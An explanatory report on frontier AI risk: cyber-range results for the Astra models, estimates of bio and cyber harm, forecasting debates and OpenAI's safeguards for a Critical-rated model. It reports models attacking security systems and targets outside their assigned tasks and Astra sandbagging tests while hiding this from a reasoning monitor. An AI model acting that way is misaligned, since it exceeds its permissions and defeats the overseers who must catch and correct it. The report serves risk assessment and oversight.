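Even when Mythos Preview failed in April, it usually completed many of the steps. It averaged 22 of the 32, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview confused people at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some benchmark results came from an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Results on The Last Ones fit this account, since the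 earlier version and GPT-5.5 each solved it three times in ten.

The Last Ones was an easier target than a well-run company's network would be. AISI's two early ranges had weak defences, gave the model a foothold in the network at the start, and contained a route the builders had put in for it to find. In April, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system and would need harder ranges to find out.

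AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, represents an ordinary corporate network, not a power station as its name might suggest. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as having no intentionally planted route to compromise, and its builders could not be sure that there was a way in.

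AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has one fewer run than GPT-6.2 Astra because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to solve | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
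| Median cost | $429 | $168 |
| Fastest run | Not given | 5 hours 18 minutes, for about $50 |

According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI believes the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

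Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range reliably. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much better evidence of the model's consistency than of what share of real companies it could break into. Running the model once on each of twelve different networks would have been a better test of that share, but it would have cost AISI much more.

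The price may matter as much as the success rate. If an attacker had the model without its safeguards, attacking 100 companies with networks about as hard as Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, at $168 each. The real cost would be higher, because $168 covers only the use of the model, not setting it up or hiding who is behind the attack. A skilled human team would have to choose among the companies. Attacks on infrastructure are harder to contain when many happen at once, so a low price for each extra attempt could make the worst cases more likely.

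### How much do the limits matter?

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) names three limits, which do not all weaken the same conclusion: AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

Testers can only measure a model's capability with its safeguards switched off, so switching them off does not weaken the finding about capability. As AISI points out, the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the product. The test without safeguards would be the more realistic one if someone had stolen or published the model's weights.

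The absence of defenders is a more serious limitation. In an ordinary company, a security team or its software may spot an intruder and cut off access, but in Zero Energy the models could act conspicuously without being stopped. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges published in June, found that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. When facing defences, they set off traps and left warning signs, and their results varied from one run to the next.

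Those systems came before Astra, so the finding may be out of date, but Irregular's results suggest that it still partly holds. Astra did much better than Sol at most kinds of task, but on short tests of evasion (broadly, avoiding detection) it scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. The success rate might therefore be noticeably lower on a defended version of Zero Energy.

How much lower depends on the defender. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could finish overnight, and its median run took less than a day. Even OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in, and a small utility may have no security staff. A range without defenders is fairly realistic for such a utility, but it leaves out one of the main obstacles to attacking a large bank.

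The setup error gave the models internal access that AISI had not intended. This weakens the claim that they could break into such a network from outside, which is often a difficult stage of an attack. It has less effect on the claim that they could take over the network once inside. Real attackers often buy or steal initial access, and AISI's two earlier ranges provided it deliberately. Sol presumably had the same advantage, since AISI tested it on the same range, but it never succeeded, so the error can't easily explain the difference between the models.

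Even with these limits, the results support AISI's narrower conclusion that the models can compromise a fairly secure, unmonitored network without human help, when they start from a better position than AISI planned. It is still unknown whether they could do the same to a well-staffed company from outside. AISI said in April that it would add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, and results from those tests would provide much better evidence on this question.

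### Ability and inclination

In all of these tests, the model is told to attack something. Whether a model would attack something it had been told to leave alone matters more for loss of control, and OpenAI built a test of this after the Hugging Face break-in. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests according to OpenAI's September safety update, and in 48% according to its launch announcement. Astra did not attack them in any of the tests.

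A score of zero is reassuring only about the particular situation tested. UK government testers have seen GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task in other simulations, so the improvement did not carry over to every setting. A test modelled on the last incident is also likely to miss future incidents that take a different form.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most of them used basic methods to get in. Tests of hacking ability can therefore cause the harm they are supposed to measure, so developers have to contain a model before they know how capable it is.

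### Tests on industrial systems

Zero Energy resembles a utility's office network. Tests with operational technology bear most directly on power cuts and unsafe water, but there are far fewer of them.

AISI's second early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

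The industrial range therefore looks harder than the office one, but ten attempts at each is too few to be sure. If the two ranges were equally hard, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time. The change between April and May is stronger evidence, because the newer version finished the industrial range in three attempts. If obscure industrial equipment had been the main obstacle, a model that got better at ordinary hacking should still have got stuck, only a little later on. General hacking skill seems to have carried over to industrial systems quite well, at least in a simulation.

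AISI's latest result on Cooling Tower predates Astra's release. Judging by their results on Zero Energy, the Astra models would probably do better on Cooling Tower than Mythos Preview did, but this is a guess from tests on office networks. Testing Astra on an industrial range would be more useful for assessing the risk to infrastructure than another test on a corporate one.

An October 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen partly fills the gap. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated industrial laboratory. They moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them, though they had not seen the systems before. In one test, an agent that had already compromised the edge of the network took just over 16 minutes to reach the industrial controls.

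This is relevant to a dispute among industrial specialists over how much AI can shorten the time needed to study an unfamiliar plant, which took the attackers in Ukraine months. If a model can make sense of new equipment in minutes, attackers could need far less time.

One reason for caution is that Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits when clients worry about this threat. Another is that a laboratory has far less equipment than a working plant, and disrupting a city's supply would take much more than moving one machine. Success in a laboratory shows that a model can reach and operate industrial controls, but not how much damage would follow once a real plant's safety systems and staff responded.

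Results on office networks are stronger and more recent than those on industrial systems. AISI has repeatedly tested the best OpenAI models on a hardened corporate network. Its industrial result comes from an older model that succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts on an undefended test range. This is only slightly reassuring for utilities, because a break-in on the office network was enough to stop Colonial Pipeline.

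### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published, arguing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

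The advice is more cautious than the headline, since none of these measures is new, and it is consistent with what the agency had seen in real attacks. A week earlier, the agency had reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were mostly combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

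The hacking in the tests was more advanced than in the real attacks. In AISI's range, the best models did original research to break into a well-protected network, while real attackers used weaker models to get into networks whose owners had neglected basic security. This gap had already narrowed over the autumn. In September, Martin could still report that record numbers of software fixes had not come with a comparable rise in attacks. The gap may close as stronger models become more widely available.

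NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. The officials making this forecast want organisations to spend more on security, but the test results make it more believable than it would have been a year ago.

For utilities, taking equipment off the public internet is more practical than installing fixes within hours, because a treatment plant may have to wait months for a planned shutdown.

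## How are the likelihood and size of the harm estimated?

Tests of biology and hacking measure what a model, or a person using it, can do. Anyone deciding whether to release or restrict a model also needs some idea of how often people would use that ability to cause a catastrophe, and how bad it would be.

### From a scenario to a number

In the basic calculation, analysts estimate expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They do this once without the model and once with it, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

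| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 6,000 |

"Expected" here means averaged over many years. Most years would have no deaths, and a rare year would have 100,000. The model raises the chance of at least one success in a year from about 1% to 6%.

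The model adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. It would add 1,000 if it only doubled the number of attempts, and 2,000 if it only tripled the chance of success. The other 2,000 arise because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them up would miss two-fifths of the increase.

The chance of success has the larger effect in this example, and uplift trials come closer to measuring it than the other inputs. But a trial with 77 people per group is too small to measure a success rate of 0.3%. The number of attempts depends on people's intentions, which no test of a model can measure. Deaths per success depend on the pathogen and on how quickly health authorities respond. If each input could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 220 to 162,000, rather than 6,000.

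The ratio between the two results is more reliable than either result alone. The number of deaths per successful attack cancels out as long as the model does not change it, so an analyst can say that the model multiplies the risk by six without knowing how many people an attack would kill. But six times a negligible risk may still be negligible, so decision-makers usually need the absolute figures too.

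### A published estimate for biology

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made this kind of calculation for an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The six inputs include how many people have the ability to start one, how many would try and how many people would die. Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical future in which developers have added no safeguards and AI gives beginners substantial help.

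| | Baseline | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The baseline guess is that about 3 in 100 million people with a science degree would try in a given year, which is hundreds of times lower than the 1 in 100,000 used earlier to illustrate how risk grows with the number of actors. Righetti doubles this guess in the AI scenario, reasoning that an easier project would attract more people.

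The estimate of expected deaths depends heavily on the interaction between ability and willingness. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates with the ability, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share willing was raised, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. Raising both took the total above 100,000.

Deaths per epidemic can matter just as much as the chance of an epidemic. In a further scenario, AI gives more people access to known dangers and also helps experts produce a worse pathogen. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000.

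According to Righetti, the evidence is strongest on how many trained people exist and how severe natural epidemics have been, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether what they released would spread. The uncertainty compounds with each step of the estimate. Reviewers' typical ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

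The rows of the table do not multiply exactly (0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000) because the figures are medians, the middle results of 100,000 simulations that drew each input at random from its range. A median is a cautious headline figure, but it understates the average when a few results are enormous. If the simulated results are spread evenly around the middle on a logarithmic scale, as the published ranges roughly suggest, the average is about four times the median. The baseline for expected deaths, which are an average, would then be nearer 8,000 than 2,000.

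Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the estimates. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who has criticised security assessments for neglecting practical skill. The group's median estimate rose from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths a year, fairly close to Righetti's result, although some individuals gave ranges that did not overlap. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates first, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

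Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That is debatable, because OpenAI defines severe harm by the size of an outcome, not by its size multiplied by its probability. Righetti recommends using targeted safeguards and weighing this risk against other causes of death, such as natural pandemics.

### What forecasters expect

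Another approach is to ask people directly for the final probability. The largest such exercise on AI and biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

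| Condition | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row were measures to stop users getting round a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. In the institute's scenario, developers also kept the weights of frontier models private. The forecast is less comforting today because open-weight models already beat virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, though nobody has shown that they help beginners on a scale close to that in the third row.

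Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. OpenAI's o3 matched a top team on the virology test by April 2025, a few months after the experts answered.

The risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s probably imagines it alongside everything else AI will be able to do by then, so the same result in 2025 may mean less. A second survey supports this. After o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 77 people in connection with the Active Site trial, and their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different and the question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But it suggests that people raise their forecasts more when they imagine a worrying result than when they learn it has happened.

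The participants also disagreed widely. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Because the survey counted accidental releases as human-caused, some of the 0.3% is unrelated to weapons.

After the trial found no significant benefit from AI, 65 of the participants gave a second forecast. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved much closer together. The institute interprets this convergence as growing consensus, but some of it may be conformity, because the participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

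Forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Virologists' predictions for the laboratory trial were less accurate than superforecasters'. The median virologist predicted that 30% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster predicted 8% and 16%. The actual rates were both below 7%. Both groups of forecasters were small, so the difference in their accuracy may not hold up.

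Most participants now expect slow progress. They forecast that 7% of beginners would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could again be too low, since the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held beginners back in 2025.

### MIT's survey of AI risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once assuming no additional measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

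MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

| Level | Loss of life | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | At most a brief, local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Regional disruption or failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million |
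| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Regional or national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Continental or global collapse | $100 billion or more |

If an event caused several kinds of harm, the worst one determined its level. The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as the loss of just over $10 billion from the 2017 NotPetya attack.

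The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years if no additional measures were taken. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks with the most severe expected harm, and their chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with practical measures. The survey put biological weapons, other weapons and cyberattacks into one category, so its results don't show which of them worried the experts most. It counted infrastructure damage as a type of harm, not as a separate risk. The experts did not place utilities, which the survey grouped with trade and transport, among the three most vulnerable sectors.

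These percentages may be too high. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap a good deal, which lowers the implied figure, but few people plan their lives as if a catastrophe were anywhere near that likely. The published figures are also means, which a few alarmed experts can pull up. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10%. And people who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may hesitate to leave the last one nearly empty.

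MIT argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is true, and they would treat a 2% chance the same way. The survey is more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them.

### Models of cyber risk

Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to compare their estimates with records of past attacks. The most detailed attempt at an estimate comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, including the disruption of infrastructure. Each has four inputs: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage from a success. The three-part calculation combines the first two.

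The researchers first used incident data and past cases to estimate each input for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts answered for one scenario. To scale up the process, the researchers had language models play the part of experts in the others. A computer then drew values for every input from the experts' ranges, thousands of times, to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

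In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the total risk. A model able to complete every task in both benchmarks increased it significantly further. No single input explained the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either beginners or skilled attackers more. These results weaken arguments that rest on one mechanism, such as AI turning amateurs into experts.

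Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many people would attack, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The simulated experts' estimates of added risk tended to be lower than the humans' and less uncertain, especially for highly capable AI. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on these simulated estimates, which may therefore be least reliable for the most dangerous models. The totals also count only economic damage, which is a poor measure of a blackout that kills people.

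In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the project, its researchers accept that relying on just two benchmarks is probably the main limitation. They doubt that the scores are very informative about the impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and are working to add evidence from cyber ranges. A report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), proposes basing developers' cyber thresholds on similar networks of linked probabilities.

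In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data, as NotPetya did. In each round, they asked 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters what would happen if an open-weight AI model without safeguards gave many moderately skilled hackers an ability that few people have today. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, three and a half times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline.

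The same survey shows how much the estimate depends on the method. When experts were asked for the total damage from such worms in a year, their median answer was about $15 billion without the AI advance and $67 billion with it. Halstead and Righetti found the $15 billion baseline implausible because the two major worms since 2009 caused about $11 billion of damage in total, or less than $1 billion a year. They put more weight on a calculation that built the risk up from ability, willingness and damage, in which the advance added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

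Estimates of the damage from a single attack vary even more. Halstead and Righetti used several methods to estimate how bad the worms of 2017 could have been. Counting only the cost of replacing destroyed computers gave $25 billion. Scaling up an official's estimate of the harm to Ukraine's economy gave $408 billion. Extending the early growth of WannaCry, one of the worms, by 13 hours gave more than $3 trillion. They settled on roughly $100 billion, partly because defenders would have disconnected machines as the worm spread and partly because a company whose operations have already stopped loses little more when its remaining computers fail.

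These forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median expert expected the advance in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti wrote in 2026 that both dates already looked conservative.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do; by reasoning from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids; or by relying on personal judgement. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no such theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan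 and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. Someone who badly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore still score very well. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting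 it.

Their deepest objection is political. A government that limits what people may do, for example by restricting open-weight models, owes them an explanation that reasonable people can examine. A guess at the probability of harm is not such an explanation, and when billions of lives could be lost, even a guess of 1% seems to justify almost any restriction.

This argument is about extinction, and it applies only partly to scenarios in which AI helps people cause epidemics or blackouts. Past computer worms, blackouts and natural epidemics give some basis for estimating damage. But no deliberate attack has caused an epidemic of the kind the forecasters had in mind, so estimates of its likelihood rest largely on judgement. The point about scoring applies in full, because ten years without such an epidemic would be very weak evidence about which forecast was right. The chance of that happening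 is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5%.

Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful and can help policymakers. Hickman discloses working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. According to a summary posted with the piece, forecasts create accountability by showing who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this argument, since they support forecasting AI milestones, but it does little to defend an estimate of a 0.3% risk.

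A better defence of numerical estimates is that they reveal disagreement. Two people may both call the risk "significant" when one means 0.01% and the other 10%. If they fill in the same calculation, they may find that they agree on how many people could attack and disagree only on how many would. Halstead and Righetti similarly argue that explicit estimates, even deeply uncertain ones, are better than intuition alone. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends ranges, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of exact figures. This seems sensible, because few of the estimates are precise enough to justify even one significant digit.

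One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked that policies also be good if the risk is high. That is a fair request, but few policies are good in both cases, so somebody still has to judge which case is more likely.

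### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains why a single probability can mislead. For example, a person might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the degree of belief in rolling a star is one-sixth. Up to four sides could have a star, so the plausibility is four-sixths. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say one-third, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star. The gap between one-sixth and four-sixths is ignorance, and more evidence would narrow it.

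An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have strong evidence that the odds are one in four, or might have almost no evidence, with slightly more against catastrophe than for it. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In Lohn's terms, such a rule responds to plausibility. The developer has to act unless the evidence against the capability is good enough, even if it has not shown that its model is dangerous or estimated the chance of an attack. This is appealing when tests are imperfect and waiting for proof of the danger could mean waiting for a pandemic. It also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because better tests may let them show that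 a model is safe to release more freely.

The rule still depends on an estimate of harm, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose, using invented figures, that restricting a biology model costs society $2 billion a year in slower research and prevents 80% of the harm if the model is dangerous. Righetti estimates the added harm from a dangerous model at about $100 billion a year, so the restrictions would prevent $80 billion of it. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2.5%. But Righetti's range for the harm is $10 billion to $1 trillion. The chance would have to be above 25% at the bottom of that range and above 0.25% at the top.

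A developer does not always need a precise probability. If everyone's estimate is above 25%, the dispute over the harm does not change the decision. But "we cannot rule it out" could mean a 40% chance or a 0.1% chance, and those call for different decisions.

Restricting a harmless model mostly hurts its legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions it refuses to answer. In cybersecurity, an unnecessary restriction can even increase the danger. Halstead and Righetti point out that restrictions make it harder for defenders, as well as attackers, to use a model to find flaws. Most of their respondents still expected restricted access to reduce the risk compared with open-weight release, but they disagreed widely about how much.

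If the developer wrongly clears a dangerous model, the result could be a catastrophe, and an open-weight model cannot be recalled after release. A mistaken restriction is easier to undo. This is a good argument for caution, but a mistaken restriction can also cause irreversible harm, for example if it delays a treatment by a year and a patient dies as a result.

The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Now that models beat specialists on exam questions, a developer may be unable to clear any new model. In that case, the rule gives the same answer every time and no longer helps to decide which models need the strictest safeguards. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of capability thresholds in general. They argue that because developers do not measure the risk itself, they cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough.

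## What is done when a model reaches the critical level?

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI staff concluded from new test results that they could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, the company released Astra to the public with a Critical rating but limited its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

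### From "cannot rule out" to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
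| 1 September | Formally rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

In its first announcement, OpenAI said it was tightening its controls on Astra. It would test the model in isolated environments, limit its access to networks and tools, encrypt its weights, and run monitors that read its reasoning and alert staff to risky behaviour.

The two-week pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

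OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing already met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of projects were still waiting on 18 August. The run that restarted on 28 August was apparently for future versions of Astra. If so, OpenAI resumed training a stronger successor four days before it rated Astra Critical.

### Did OpenAI keep its own rule?

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it published the rule in April 2025. The framework's appendix gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the gap at the time.

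OpenAI's framework still had this gap when the rule was needed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra, apparently without having published a new version.

On 1 September, OpenAI named the two dangers that its safeguards had to cover, which were malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. Two days later, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safeguards at length and summarises a confidential internal report on them. OpenAI did specify safeguards for a Critical model, but it did so by describing what it had done for Astra. Outsiders can therefore read what protection the model received, but can't check it against a standard that OpenAI had committed to beforehand.

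OpenAI probably respected much of the rule's purpose, even though doing so significantly hindered its research, but it missed its own expectation that the standard would come first. It could argue that the rule applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that until 1 September it had said only that Astra might have reached that level. By the time it gave the rating, it had chosen the safeguards. That reading is defensible, but under it the rule would have almost no effect, since a company could always choose its safeguards before giving the rating.

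OpenAI's original 2023 framework was blunter and allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. Astra might well have passed that test too, because OpenAI judged its remaining risk low enough for release.

### How strong are the safeguards?

OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards around three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the international financial system, and the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.

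| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests written to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused high-risk biology requests in SecureBio's test, safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless biology requests in the same test | 99% | 95.3% |
| Completed requests for demonstration exploits, ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Completed the same requests, approved defensive access | 90% | 92% |

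Refusals are the first layer. Astra refuses far more than Sol did, but a 91.5% refusal rate is not enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test used unusually difficult requests, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs to notice people who keep trying. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky, and can suspend or ban them.

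The second layer is monitoring. One set of monitors looks for misuse. A fast program picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower one judges whether to block the answer. Another set looks for a model exceeding its instructions. Inside the company, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This one-hour target is much shorter than the six days OpenAI took in July to notice suspicious activity after the Hugging Face break-in had ended. It is also about a fifth of the time that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, needed for its fastest takeover of AISI's test network. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

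Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In one test with 400 questions, OpenAI told the models to answer wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor, so the test shows what it can do when instructed. The result still matters for capability ratings, because a model that can fail tests unnoticed could be rated too low. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

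Staged access is the third layer, and the last two rows of the table show how much depends on it. Demonstration exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, but they could also help attackers. Astra almost never completes requests for them from ordinary users, but nearly always does for users approved under a programme OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue. The protection therefore depends on OpenAI approving the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. Even approved users face limits. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

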